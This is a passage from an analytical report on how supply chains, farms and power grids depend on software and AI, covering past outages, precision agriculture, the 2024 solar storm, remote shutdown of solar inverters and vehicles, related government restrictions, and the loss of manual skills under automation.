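The shares measure different things over different periods, and the companies themselves reported most of them, so a difference between 80% and 90% means little. The difference between those figures and almost zero is more informative. The machines that cut meat, brew beer or lift containers survived in every case. Firms managed well by hand when an order was simple enough to write on paper, but badly when each step depended on a lost record.

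### What would be different with AI

As of 2026, it is hard to find a clear public case of freight stopping because an AI model or its cloud host failed. The older outages are still useful because AI systems share several weak points with the software that failed. A vendor can send a faulty model to every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did with its pattern file. AI agents also need accounts and permissions, so losing a central directory would lock them out along with the staff. Even a working scheduling model could not have helped Delta much without data on where the crews were.

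Losing only an AI model should in one respect be easier to survive than Maersk's outage, in which the company lost nearly everything at once. The stock list and the PCs would still work.

A model that keeps running but gives bad answers could be worse than an outage. Everyone at Maersk and Delta could see that their computers had failed, but a model could send slightly too little stock to every shop for days before anyone noticed. Maersk could also rebuild its own network with enough people and a hard drive from Lagos, whereas a company that rents a model through the cloud couldn't repair it, because it has no copy to rebuild from.

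### Why these companies could recover

The public record probably makes recovery look easier than it is. Most victims of NotPetya said little about it, and firms that never recovered are not around to describe what happened. Maersk also had staff who knew how to move containers without the usual systems. Ukrainian grid crews in 2015 and staff at the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019 could likewise work without theirs. Snabe warned that people will no longer be able to make up for an attack by working harder once documents are all digital and ships sail themselves.

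Competitors mattered at least as much as memory. Maersk's Rotterdam terminals handled about a third of the port's trade, and the port's two other large operators kept working. Delta's planes were more than 90% full that weekend, but one stranded Delta passenger booked a flight home on Frontier, which had largely recovered. If one AI supplier served most ports or airlines, its failure could remove these alternatives all at once.

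Outside help would also run short if an outage hit many more companies at once. After NotPetya, Maersk borrowed cloud engineers from companies the attack had missed, and used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send new software to its offices. The attack hit about 7,000 companies, a tiny fraction of the world's businesses, but Maersk still could not find enough USB sticks in the shops.

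## How much food production depends on AI and precision farming

Losing software could do more lasting harm to a farm than to a delivery firm, because a farmer who misses the planting season has to wait a year, while a delivery firm can clear a backlog by working longer hours once its computers are back. The harm depends on which software stops. Most of the electronics on a modern farm are used for precision agriculture, which uses positioning, sensors and data to vary the work within a field. Only a small part of precision agriculture uses learned models.

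### How the equipment works

Satellite-guided steering, the most familiar precision tool, is conventional automation. A receiver on the tractor works out its position from satellite signals, and a feedback controller turns the wheels to hold a straight line. The driver still turns the tractor at the end of the field. Uncorrected satellite positions can be wrong by a few metres, which is too much for planting rows 30 inches apart, so the most accurate systems use a base station at a known location. The station measures the error and broadcasts a correction that keeps the tractor accurate to within an inch.

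Other tools use the same position signal. Section control shuts off individual planter rows or spray nozzles over ground the machine has already covered. A yield monitor measures the grain flowing into a combine harvester and records where it came from. The farmer can use the resulting map to plan how much fertiliser to put on each part of the field, and a variable-rate spreader follows the plan. The spreader doesn't need a learned model, though one may help to draw up the plan.

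Camera-guided sprayers are AI controllers. GAO's *Precision Agriculture* describes how cameras on the sprayer photograph the ground, an onboard computer identifies the weeds with a machine-learning model, and a nozzle opens over each one. Robotic weeders identify weeds the same way but cut them with blades. Driverless tractors use onboard computers to interpret data from their sensors. One model GAO describes stops when it meets an obstacle and does not move again until the farmer restarts it.

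| Equipment | Learned model? | What the farmer does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided steering | No | Steers by hand, with less even rows |
| Section control | No | Wastes some seed and chemicals, or waits |
| Yield map | No | Uses last year's map |
| Variable-rate spreader | Sometimes, for the plan | Spreads the same amount everywhere |
| Camera-guided sprayer | Yes | Sprays the whole field |
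| Robotic weeder | Yes | Sprays, or hires people with hoes |
| Driverless tractor | Yes | Drives it, if it has a cab |
| Milking robot | Sometimes | Gets it repaired the same day |

Milking can be delayed least, because cows that go unmilked for a day are in pain and may fall ill. A milking robot handles about 60 cows a day, according to GAO. If a farm with 120 cows lost both its robots and had no other milking equipment, milking the herd twice a day by hand would take 30 hours of work, assuming one person could milk eight cows an hour. Few farms could find enough workers by that evening. The farm depends critically on its robots, but a power cut or a broken robotic arm would stop them just as a faulty AI model would.

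If the camera system on a camera-guided sprayer fails, a farmer can switch to spraying the whole field within minutes, but this uses more herbicide. John Deere (2025) says customers using its See & Spray system cut their use of non-residual herbicide, which kills weeds that have already come up, by nearly 50%, so they would need about twice as much without it. One farmer could probably buy the extra herbicide the same day, but dealers might run out if every such system failed in the same week of June.

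### Which farms have it

Only 22% of American farms used any precision agriculture in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's survey *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). The share was 50% in North Dakota, 42% in Iowa and Illinois, and 4% in West Virginia. The national figure was 27% two years earlier. It seems unlikely that so many farmers scrapped their equipment, so the fall may partly reflect who answered the survey and how they read the question, which covers technologies from satellite steering to electronic ear tags.

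The national figure also understates how automated American agriculture is, because USDA counts any place that sells $1,000 of produce a year as a farm. Large farms were far more likely to have the equipment in 2023, according to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Informa Markets' *USDA* gives the figures for small farms from the same research.

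| American crop farms, 2023 | Small | Midsize | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided steering | 9% | 52% | 70% |
| Yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps | 13% | – | 68% |

The shares are higher still when measured by land. In the two biggest crops, guidance was used on 58% of corn acres and 54% of soybean acres, and variable-rate equipment on 37% and 25%, according to GAO figures reported by Farm Progress (2024). USDA's *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* reports that guidance is also used on more than half the land planted with wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice, but that maps and variable-rate equipment are used on only 5 to 25%.

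The equipment that does use AI is much rarer. CropLife (2026), a trade magazine, worked with Purdue University to survey 96 farm suppliers, mostly in the Midwest. The suppliers estimated that their customers' use of driverless grain carts and sprayers with machine vision was mostly still in single-digit percentages. Deere's figures are consistent with this. Farmers used its See & Spray system on about five million acres in 2025, equal to less than 3% of the land Americans plant with corn and soybeans.

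Surveys in other countries use different questions, so farm size is a more useful guide to the rest of the world. Vincent Ricciardi and colleagues (2018) compiled data on 154 crops in 55 countries. Farms smaller than two hectares, about three football pitches, grew 29% of the world's crops measured in calories and supplied 32% of its food, according to Our World in Data's *Smallholders produce one-third of the world’s food* (2021). Sarah Lowder, Marco Sánchez and Raffaele Bertini (2021) put the share at about 35%, according to *Small family farmers produce a third of the world’s food* (2021) from FAO, the UN's food agency. The familiar claim that small farmers grow 70 or 80% of the world's food comes from confusing them with family farmers, some of whom own thousands of hectares.

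The two studies agree on how much of the world's food small farms produce, but not on how much land they use. Ricciardi and colleagues estimate that small farms use 24% of the world's farmland, while Lowder and colleagues estimate only 12%, so their agreement on food may be partly luck. Both relied on patchy farm censuses, some of them decades old. Small farms' share of food production also varies widely between countries, from about 80% in China to low single digits in Brazil, according to FAO.

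FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* estimates that farms larger than 50 hectares supply about 60% of the world's dietary energy, while farms under two hectares grow nearly 60% of the food in poorer countries. Most farms with satellite steering are probably those over 50 hectares. A smallholder in Bihar may hire a contractor whose tractor has satellite steering, but could also hire one whose tractor does not.

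### What the tools add

Independent studies mostly find modest benefits. Using data from 1996 to 2013, USDA researchers estimated that mapping raised operating profits on an average corn farm by almost 3%, guidance by 2.5% and variable-rate equipment by 1.1%. Higher profit doesn't necessarily mean more food, because a farmer who saves fertiliser earns more without growing more corn.

There is less evidence on yields. In a pasture trial that GAO cites, guidance raised production by 2.7 to 6.5% but also increased fuel use, which farmers usually expect it to reduce. Guidance raises peanut yields more because peanuts grow underground, where the driver can't see them. Yields were 11% lower when drivers steered by hand while digging them up.

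GAO also reports that corn farms with yield and soil maps used 35% less labour per bushel than farms without them in 2010. Maps do not automate field work, so most of that difference probably arises because farms that buy maps tend to be large and have big machines. GAO makes a similar point about profits.

Manufacturers report larger effects. The American equipment makers' association credits precision agriculture with an 8% cut in fertiliser and a 9% cut in herbicide, according to Southeast AgNet (2025). AgNavigator's *John Deere’s See & Spray saves farmers more than 31m gallons* (2025) reports that soybean growers using See & Spray gained an average of two bushels an acre, and some gained up to 4.8. The average gain is around 4%, since American soybeans yield about 50 bushels an acre. Deere ran the trials with seven universities and other partners, according to the Iowa Agribusiness Radio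 Network. Spraying less could plausibly raise yields, because herbicide can set back the crop as well as the weeds, but the trials covered one season and Deere sells the sprayers.

The herbicide savings are easier to believe than the yield gains. Deere introduced a guarantee in 2025 that farmers pay a per-acre fee only when the system saves them money, so Deere loses revenue if its cameras don't work.

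### The solar storm of May 2024

On the afternoon of 10 May 2024, tractors across the American Midwest began to lose their satellite positioning in the middle of corn planting. The strongest geomagnetic storm in twenty years, later named after the space scientist Jennifer Gannon, was under way. Charged particles from the sun had disturbed the upper atmosphere, which distorted the satellite signals passing through it. Many farmers had never heard of this happening and looked for a fault in the tractor.

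Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* that farms lost usable guidance for about four hours and had lingering trouble over the next two days. Receivers that took their corrections from a single radio mast, or from the free government service, seem to have done worse than those using paid satellite services or networks of masts. Some farmers kept planting and got crooked rows, while others stopped because section control was also out and seed is expensive. One Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her John Deere had no switch for planting manually (*Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, 2026).

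Four hours matters in May because corn loses yield quickly when farmers plant it late. Griffin and colleagues use these figures for the eastern Corn Belt, which assume that the farmer harvests at the best remaining time:

| Planted in the week ending | Share of full yield |
|---|---|
| 12 May | 98% |
| 19 May | 94% |
| 26 May | 84% |
| 2 June | 74% |
| 9 June | 56% |

The first week of planting delay lowers yield by 4 percentage points, and the fourth lowers it by 18. A farmer whose guidance fails for a week in January loses no yield and may not notice. The receiver's buffer time is therefore months in winter but perhaps a few days in a wet May. May 2024 was wet in several states, and Illinois farmers had planted only 42% of their corn by May 12.

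A planter that sows 16 rows at once covers 21.2 acres an hour, so losing four hours leaves 84.8 acres unplanted. If the planter was already scheduled for every dry day left in the season, the farm has to plant that many acres after the planned finish. Suppose the acres are Illinois corn, which normally yields 203 bushels an acre, and the delay moves their planting from a week that gives 98% of normal yield to one that gives 74%. The farm then loses 84.8 × 203 × 0.24, or about 4,100 bushels, worth $16,500 at $4 a bushel. With a smaller planter and only one week's delay, it loses about 500 bushels, worth $2,100.

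Griffin and colleagues estimate a loss across twelve states of between 17.4 million and 424 million bushels, or $70 million to $1.7 billion. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many farms lost guidance, so the researchers assumed that between 25% and 75% of the farms that had it lost it. MPR News reports an average loss of $17,000 per affected farm, but that is close to the study's worst case for Illinois.

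The upper half of the range looks too high. It would be right only if farmers planted the displaced acres around the start of June, but corn planting had caught up with its long-term average by 26 May. Some farmers presumably worked four hours later on another night. An Illinois study that Griffin and colleagues also cite puts the loss from a three-week delay at 10 percentage points instead of 24. In AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline*, a farm lender said at the time that there had been scattered delays but no major disruption.

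Even the highest estimate is small compared with the national crop. USDA (2025) counted 14.9 billion bushels of corn in 2024, with a record yield per acre, so the estimated losses equal 0.1 to 2.8% of the harvest. The storm could still have reduced yields despite the record, because good weather later in the summer may have hidden the loss. Nobody has compared the yields of farms that lost their signal with those of similar farms that kept it, which would be a proper natural experiment.

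The storm tested farms' dependence on satellite positioning rather than on AI, which can recognise a weed in a camera image without a satellite signal. It is still the best available evidence of what happens when thousands of farms lose the same digital tool at the worst time of year. The disruption lasted only hours. If it had lasted weeks, farmers would have had to plant without guidance, which their machines are no longer designed to do. Planters used to have mechanical arms that scratched a line for the driver to follow on the next pass. Satellite guidance made these arms unnecessary, and manufacturers then built planters too wide to steer accurately without it. Griffin and colleagues therefore warn that a farm that switched guidance off would not simply return to its earlier efficiency.

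### How much food is at risk in one season

The output at risk is the share of food that comes from exposed farms multiplied by the loss on those farms. The estimate below covers two cases: the loss of learned models alone, and the loss of all precision equipment, including satellite guidance. In both cases the outage is everywhere and lasts a whole season, while fuel, machines and drivers remain available. The shares are judgements based on the figures above, not measurements.

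| What stops | Food from exposed farms | Loss on those farms | World output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned models, low case | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Learned models, high case | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| All precision equipment, low case | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| All precision equipment, high case | 42% | 24% | 10% |

For learned models, the high case assumes that a tenth of the food from farms over 50 hectares depends on them, or 6% of all food (0.1 × 60%). The tenth is roughly the top of the single-digit range in the CropLife survey, applied to the whole world. The 10% loss is based on the largest yield gain that Deere reports for See & Spray, 4.8 bushels in about 50. Both numbers are generous. Without the models, most farmers would spray the whole field and lose much less than 10%.

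For all precision equipment, the low case assumes that a third of the food from large farms is exposed and that the loss is 3%, the bottom of the range in the pasture trial. The high case assumes that farms over 50 hectares adopt the equipment at the same rate as large American crop farms (0.7 × 60% = 42%) and that they all plant three weeks late. This is close to a worst case, because a 50-hectare farm is small for Iowa and most small American farms have no guidance. O'Connor and others (2019), cited by Griffin and colleagues, estimated that losing satellite positioning during corn planting would cost $8.5 billion. That is about 12% of the value of the 2023 American corn crop, so a 10% loss for the whole world is probably too high.

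A loss of 0.6% would barely be noticeable. American corn production fell by 3% between 2023 and 2024 without causing a food crisis. A loss of 10% would be very serious, especially for countries that import their grain, because much of it would occur in exporting countries such as the United States. But most of that loss would come from disruption to satellite receivers and wide planters, which would be just as vulnerable without machine learning.

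### Fuel, fertiliser, water and power

Farmers depend far more on older inputs such as irrigation than on precision equipment. Irrigated land produces roughly 40% of the world's crops. If a season without irrigation halved that output, the world would lose about 20% of its crops, twice the loss in the high case for precision equipment. Losses would vary with climate, from less than half on some farms in wetter places to everything in deserts.

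Roughly half the world's population depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Soils hold some nitrogen from earlier years and soybeans make their own, so losing the fertiliser would reduce harvests less in the first season than in the second. The first-season loss would probably still be well over 10% of world output. Losing diesel would be worse, because tractors can't plant anything without fuel, whether or not satellite guidance is working. Large farms supply 60% of dietary energy, and most of that would be at risk if they had no diesel from spring to autumn.

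Rain-fed wheat can grow all summer without electricity, but milking machines, irrigation pumps, grain dryers and cold stores need it, as do fertiliser factories and the pumps that deliver fuel. Farms may therefore be more exposed to AI in grid control rooms than to AI in tractors. The same may be true of the software that moves food from farms to shops, since the outages described earlier emptied shelves without affecting the fields.

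### If the drivers and the old tractors were gone

The estimate assumes that somebody can still drive the machinery, which is realistic at present. Agriculture employed 892 million people in 2022, or 26% of all workers, according to FAO's *Land at the crossroads of global challenges*. That number is likely to shrink, though. Pro Farmer's *Farms Consolidating Globally* describes a projection that the number of farms will fall from 616 million in 2020 to 272 million in 2100, as people move to cities and the remaining farms grow.

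The places with the most automation also have the fewest spare workers. After the storm, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, republished Michigan Farm News' *Will the May 10 GPS outage affect farm profitability?* (2024) and added its own note that some farms no longer have the equipment, labour or expertise to go back. Old machines would help less than their numbers suggest, because they work more slowly. A four-row planter sows 5.3 acres an hour, a quarter of the rate of a 16-row planter. Planting 2,000 acres of corn takes 94 hours with the larger machine and 377 with the smaller one. At ten hours a day and five dry days a week, that is about two weeks or seven and a half. A farmer who started on 22 April with the smaller planter would still be planting in the week ending 9 June, and corn planted that week reaches only 56% of its full yield,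 according to the table above.

Now suppose that driverless tractors without cabs work the land that produces 42% of the world's food, and that no other tractors are left. If their software stopped for the whole planting season and half the year's crop on that land failed, the world would lose 21% of its output, about as much as from losing irrigation. If the software came back after three weeks, the loss would be about 10%. The result now depends mainly on how long the outage lasts, because farmers have no other way to plant. (A tractor that its manufacturer had disabled would be no use to them either, even with a cab.)

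Farming is still far from running without human operators. GAO found that driverless tractors were not yet widely available, and that some driverless farm vehicles still had a cab so that a person could take over. Buyers who want to save money will eventually question paying for a seat and steering wheel that nobody uses. But on a farm with 2,000 acres to plant in May, these cost little compared with the losses they could prevent if the automation failed.

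## Remote shutdown and software updates in inverters, vehicles and farm machines

Many tractors, buses, cars and solar inverters now have a mobile or internet link to their manufacturers, who use it to find faults and send new software. Anyone who controls that link can usually change how the machine works, and often stop it. The software in these machines is mostly conventional automation, but a learned model in a sprayer or a battery can receive updates the same way.

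### How a command reaches a machine

A remote command usually takes this route:

1. Someone with an account on the manufacturer's server enters a command or publishes an over-the-air update.
2. The machine's modem, which uses a SIM card or the owner's internet connection, collects the message from the server.
3. The machine's controller checks that the message is genuine.
4. The controller carries out the command or installs the new software.

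Controllers normally verify updates by checking a digital signature. The manufacturer signs the software with a secret key, and the controller rejects anything without a valid signature. This prevents outsiders from installing their own software, but it does not protect against a manufacturer that makes a mistake or obeys a hostile government, because those updates also have valid signatures.

A command changes what the machine is doing now, for example by lowering an inverter's output. An update can change everything the machine does from then on, including which commands it will accept. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the trade association commissioned from the consultancy DNV, describes who typically has access to solar plants:

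| | Rooftop and small commercial plants (under 1 MW) | Solar farms (over 1 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter manufacturer | Commands, settings and updates | Usually no direct access after the plant opens, but still supplies updates |
| Installer | Commands and settings, mostly for its own installations | Usually none after the plant opens |
| Owner | Everyday functions only | Full access |
| Aggregator, which runs many plants as one | Commands | Commands |
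| Grid operator | Usually nothing directly | Commands |

The people who own rooftop systems therefore have less control over them than the manufacturer does.

Most of these machines keep working when they lose their connection, and the rest stop only because someone designed them to. An inverter keeps converting power with its last settings, and a bus or tractor can still drive. When cyberattacks hit the wind turbine maker Nordex and the service company Deutsche Windtechnik in spring 2022, both firms cut their links to wind farms, and the turbines kept running under their usual operators.

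### How much solar power manufacturers can reach

DNV estimated each manufacturer's reach from that manufacturer's inverter shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023. Nobody knows exactly how many of these inverters are online, so DNV assumed 70%, though it thinks the true share for small systems is above 90%.

| Manufacturer | Country | Shipped (GW) | Reachable at 70% (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 |
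| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 |
| Growatt | China | 13 | 9 |
| SofarSolar | China | 11 | 8 |
| Ginlong Solis | China | 10 | 7 |

Campaigners and politicians have quoted larger totals from the same data. ESMC (2025), which represents European solar manufacturers, says that Huawei and Sungrow "control remote access to 168 GW". That total is the sum of their shipments (114 + 54 GW), with every unit counted as online. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (Groothuis, 2025), a question to the European Commission from a Dutch member of the European Parliament, gives more than 219 GW for six Chinese vendors. The six Chinese companies in the table shipped exactly 219 GW. Applying DNV's 70% reduces the two totals to about 118 GW and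 153 GW.

Even 153 GW probably overstates how much capacity the manufacturers can control directly, because it includes solar farms, where they usually have no direct access. About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs. If the same is true of the six companies' inverters, the companies can directly reach about 219 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 100 GW. On a bright day, perhaps half of that would be producing power at noon, and at night almost none. The shipment data end in 2023, and installers have added a great deal of capacity since.

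Europe's grid keeps about 3 GW in reserve for sudden losses. If 50 GW of remotely reachable solar is running at noon, switching off 6% of it would use up the whole reserve. European manufacturers pose this risk too, since SMA alone can reach solar capacity equal to about seven times the reserve.

A loss of 3 GW would not necessarily cause a blackout, however. When two French nuclear plants tripped in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the 49 Hz at which automatic schemes start cutting off customers. DNV estimates that a sudden loss of more than 10 GW would most likely start a cascade, but says that this threshold needs more research and will vary from place to place. Groothuis argues from the Iberian blackout that 2.2 GW was enough, but that was a voltage cascade, so it is weak evidence of how much lost power the rest of Europe could withstand.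 DNV's simulations also suggest that sudden voltage changes are a greater concern than lost power. The public version of the report leaves out the details for security reasons.

Restoring the inverters could take much longer than restarting the grid. In American government tests of five inverters, only one could restore its settings from a backup, so a technician might have to visit each of the others. Suppose a bad update disabled 5 million rooftop solar inverters of 10 kW each, or 50 GW in total. If each technician could restore five a day, 20,000 technicians would need 50 days. Other power stations could bring most customers back within a day or so, as they did in Spain, but Europe would be short of solar power for weeks.

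How likely these scenarios are is a matter of judgement. DNV scored them by multiplying ratings for impact, ease and likelihood. A mass shutdown with the manufacturer's help scored 25, while an outsider exploiting a weak login scored 36 because such break-ins are common. DNV expects existing EU rules to reduce the login risk from high to medium, but it expects the risk from a cooperating manufacturer to stay high and describes the effort that manufacturer would need as trivial. Its testers have looked for deliberate back doors in inverters and found no direct evidence of any, although they say extra communication devices are common and often poorly documented.

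### What governments have restricted

Lithuania does not let manufacturers from countries it considers high-risk, including China, remotely access plants larger than 100 kW. A third party has to handle remote maintenance and updates. The law has applied to new plants since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026. ESMC wrongly describes it as "banning inverters from China". Owners can still buy and install them.

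The European Commission has instead restricted funding through guidance from April 2026, which excludes projects from EU money if their inverters come from suppliers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. According to pv Europe's *EU funding closed to Chinese inverters, official word pending*, grid-connected projects already in the pipeline get a transition period if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May and presented them for decision before 1 November. Projects with no connection to the EU grid have until 15 April 2027. Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that the Commission refused to move the November deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewables industry.

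The guidance affects at least 14 GW of new solar a year, more than a fifth of EU installations, according to Abnett, Twidale and Chestney in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*. It does not cover the more than 200 GW of Chinese-made inverters already on the grid. That may change if the Commission follows the advice described in *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026), which is to restrict these suppliers' components and software in every part of the market, down to plug-in panels.

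China's commerce ministry says it "refuses to accept" the funding restriction. On 8 May it warned that the measure could damage trade relations, supply chains and Europe's energy transition, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). The warning about the energy transition has some support in Europe. The Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, expects installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy with less at stake, forecasts a cut of at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe through 2030, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*.

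Europe could probably replace Chinese suppliers at a moderate cost. In 2025, its factories could make about 95 GW of inverters a year, slightly more than Europe used, but they didn't always make the models buyers wanted. The IEA estimates that avoiding high-risk suppliers adds just under 2% to the cost of a solar farm and 3 to 4% to that of a typical small system. The increase is around 20% for small systems with microinverters or with hybrid inverters, which also manage a battery.

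The United States restricts new equipment more than the EU does. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk, so new models cannot get the authorisation they need to be sold. FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) cites the danger that foreign firms could turn inverters off. In August FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the grid and can communicate remotely, by wire or wirelessly.

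The American rule depends on where an inverter is made, so it covers a German inverter made in Germany as well as a Chinese one. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but the law firm Stoel Rives notes in *It Happened* that this requires a commitment to manufacture in the United States and does not depend on security. An American-made inverter could still connect to a poorly protected server. The rule doesn't affect models that were already authorised, and manufacturers may send those models protective software updates until 1 January 2029, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The regulator had to allow this because its normal rules would have blocked even security fixes.

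### Australia's emergency backstop

Australian states have deliberately made rooftop solar easier to switch off. On mild, sunny days, rooftop panels can supply nearly all the electricity a state uses. The operator still needs some large power stations running to keep the grid stable, and those stations can't reduce their output to zero. If there is nowhere else to send the surplus, rooftop solar output has to be reduced.

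Since September 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop solar systems to allow remote shutdown, and the national grid operator first used this capability in March 2021. Victoria introduced its "emergency backstop" for new household systems in October 2024. The operator tells the local network company how much solar output to cut, and the network company sends the instruction to the inverters, sometimes through the manufacturer's server.

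Remote shutdown makes the grid safer on sunny days when demand is low, but millions of inverters may eventually accept a shutdown command, and their security will then depend on who can send it. A solar installation on South Australia's flexible export plan also cuts its exports to 1.5 kW if it loses its internet connection, so a server failure could reduce the power supply.

Queensland has a simpler design for new inverter systems of 10 kVA (roughly 10 kW) or more. The network company sends a signal along the power lines to a small receiver, which switches the inverter off. Nobody can use this signal to install new software. The grid operator can switch inverters off in an emergency without relying on the manufacturer's link, although many owners will connect their inverters to the internet anyway to see their output on a phone.

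### Machines that manufacturers have stopped

The known cases outside Europe's solar industry are much smaller than the shutdown DNV studied. They provide different kinds of evidence:

| Case | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| John Deere, Ukraine, 2022 | Stolen farm machines stopped working | Deliberate use |
| Deye, United States, 2024 | Inverters shut down during a sales dispute | Use, by command or automatic check |
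| Newag, Poland, 2022 | Trains would not start after repairs at rival workshops | Locks in the software, origin disputed |
| Jeep, United States, 2025 | Cars lost power after an update | Accident |
| Yutong, Norway, 2025 | Tests found that the manufacturer could stop a bus | Capability, with no known use |

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. CNN, citing a local businessman, reported that some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely. This is the clearest case of a remote lock working across a front line. However, the thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and stopping a country's harvest would require locking far more than 27 machines.

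In November 2024, some American owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found them switched off, with a message saying they were not allowed in the country. Sol-Ark sold Deye's inverters in the United States under its own brand, and the disabled units had reached customers through other sellers. Deye said the units lacked American safety certification and an automatic check had blocked them. Reuters reported that the shutdown came from China but could not establish how many inverters it affected. A manufacturer can therefore disable working equipment in another country over a commercial matter, whether an employee sends the command or the software does it automatically.

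Several trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop serviced them in 2022. The workshop hired a group of Polish security researchers, Dragon Sector, who reported finding instructions in the trains' software that locked them if they stayed for a long time at the coordinates of rival workshops. Newag denied installing the locks and sued the researchers. If the researchers' account is right, the locks worked without a command from outside, so disconnecting the modem would not have protected the railway.

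In October 2025, Jeep's parent company Stellantis accidentally sent a faulty software update to Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and some lost power while people were driving them, in a few cases on motorways. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a corrected one over the same remote connection. The cars could still receive it, unlike the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed.

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, examined the communications of a new Chinese bus made by Yutong and an older Dutch bus, though no incident had prompted the test. It drove both buses into a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile link to update software and diagnose faults, with access to the battery and power systems. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus but not steer it. The Dutch bus could not receive remote updates.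 Yutong said it used vehicle data for maintenance and followed local law.

Deliberate shutdowns so far have been local and mostly commercial, and there is no well-documented case of a government ordering a manufacturer to switch off another country's machines. The lack of such cases is weak evidence about what would happen in a war, because a government would have little reason to reveal this capability in peacetime, and using it once would probably drive away its manufacturers' foreign customers.

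### Which remedies would help

Cutting the remote connection completely is the simplest defence. Ruter found that it could isolate the Yutong bus by removing its SIM card. But the owner then loses remote security fixes and diagnosis, and someone has to visit each machine to update it. That is practical for a depot with 300 buses but much less so for solar inverters on 5 million roofs.

DNV would let the manufacturer keep the link but limit how many inverters it can change at once. A traditional power station rarely exceeds 1.5 GW and has its own controls, so no single control room could switch off much more than that. DNV recommends a similar cap for aggregated solar, with separate systems for any capacity above it, and updates in batches. If a manufacturer could update only 2% of its inverters a day, a bad update to Huawei's reachable 80 GW would affect at most 1.6 GW on the first day, which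 the European reserve could cover. However, the full update would take 50 days, and some inverters would keep a known security flaw for that long. Updating in batches also helps only if the fault appears early.

Independent reviewers could inspect each update before its release, but DNV doubts that this would work for routine updates. Inspection is slow and expensive, and reviewers can miss hidden code. DNV prefers a protected area in the inverter's hardware that would keep critical functions safe even from a malicious update. Existing inverters would probably need new hardware for this.

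Another possibility is for machines to install an update only if both the manufacturer and the owner have signed it with their own keys. Ruter could test an update on one bus before signing it for the rest. Homeowners would probably approve whatever appeared on the screen, so for rooftop inverters it would make more sense for the grid operator or another regulated company to hold the second key. That company would need to protect its key, because anyone who stole it could block every security fix in the company's area.

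Repair rights help after a machine has stopped, because the owner does not have to wait for the manufacturer if independent mechanics have the diagnostic software and can reset a lock. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere in January 2025, accusing it of reserving its full repair software for its own dealers. However, a tool that unlocks a farmer's combine harvester could also unlock a stolen one. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by requiring proof of ownership, but a farmer would still be stuck if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt or its government had forbidden it to help. An independent registry that held the unlock codes would avoid that problem.

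For solar power, the most promising remedy is probably local control of the commands that start or stop an inverter or change its output. Under DNV's proposal, only a regulated company could send these commands, through a secure gateway at each site. The manufacturer could still monitor its equipment and send updates, but the regulated company could suspend that connection in an emergency. Germany is already installing smart meter gateways that could carry these commands, although they currently control household demand such as heat pumps, not inverters. Germany has more than 800 municipal utilities, many of them too small to run such a system alone.

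Lithuania has shown that a country can impose this kind of separation on existing plants as well as new ones. But its law covers only plants above 100 kW, so it leaves out household rooftop solar, where manufacturers have the most direct access and owners are least able to check how it is used.

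## The loss of manual skills and non-digital backups

If a grid company disconnects a faulty control program, people have to do the program's work with whatever skills and equipment they still have. Companies rarely decide to give these up, but staff stop practising because the software works, and nobody replaces the old switch panel when it wears out.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators lose manual skills in automated chemical plants and similar industries. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so operators need more skill than usual, but they have had little practice running the plant by hand.

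An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with a few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that.

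After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Good automation can make monitoring even harder by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the trend from the operator until the system can no longer compensate. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched it to manual.

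Skill decay affects operators who could once do the job manually, and practice can slow it. Operators who joined after the automation may never have learned the manual job, so a refresher course would not be enough for them. Misplaced trust is a separate problem, because even a skilled operator may stop checking the machine.

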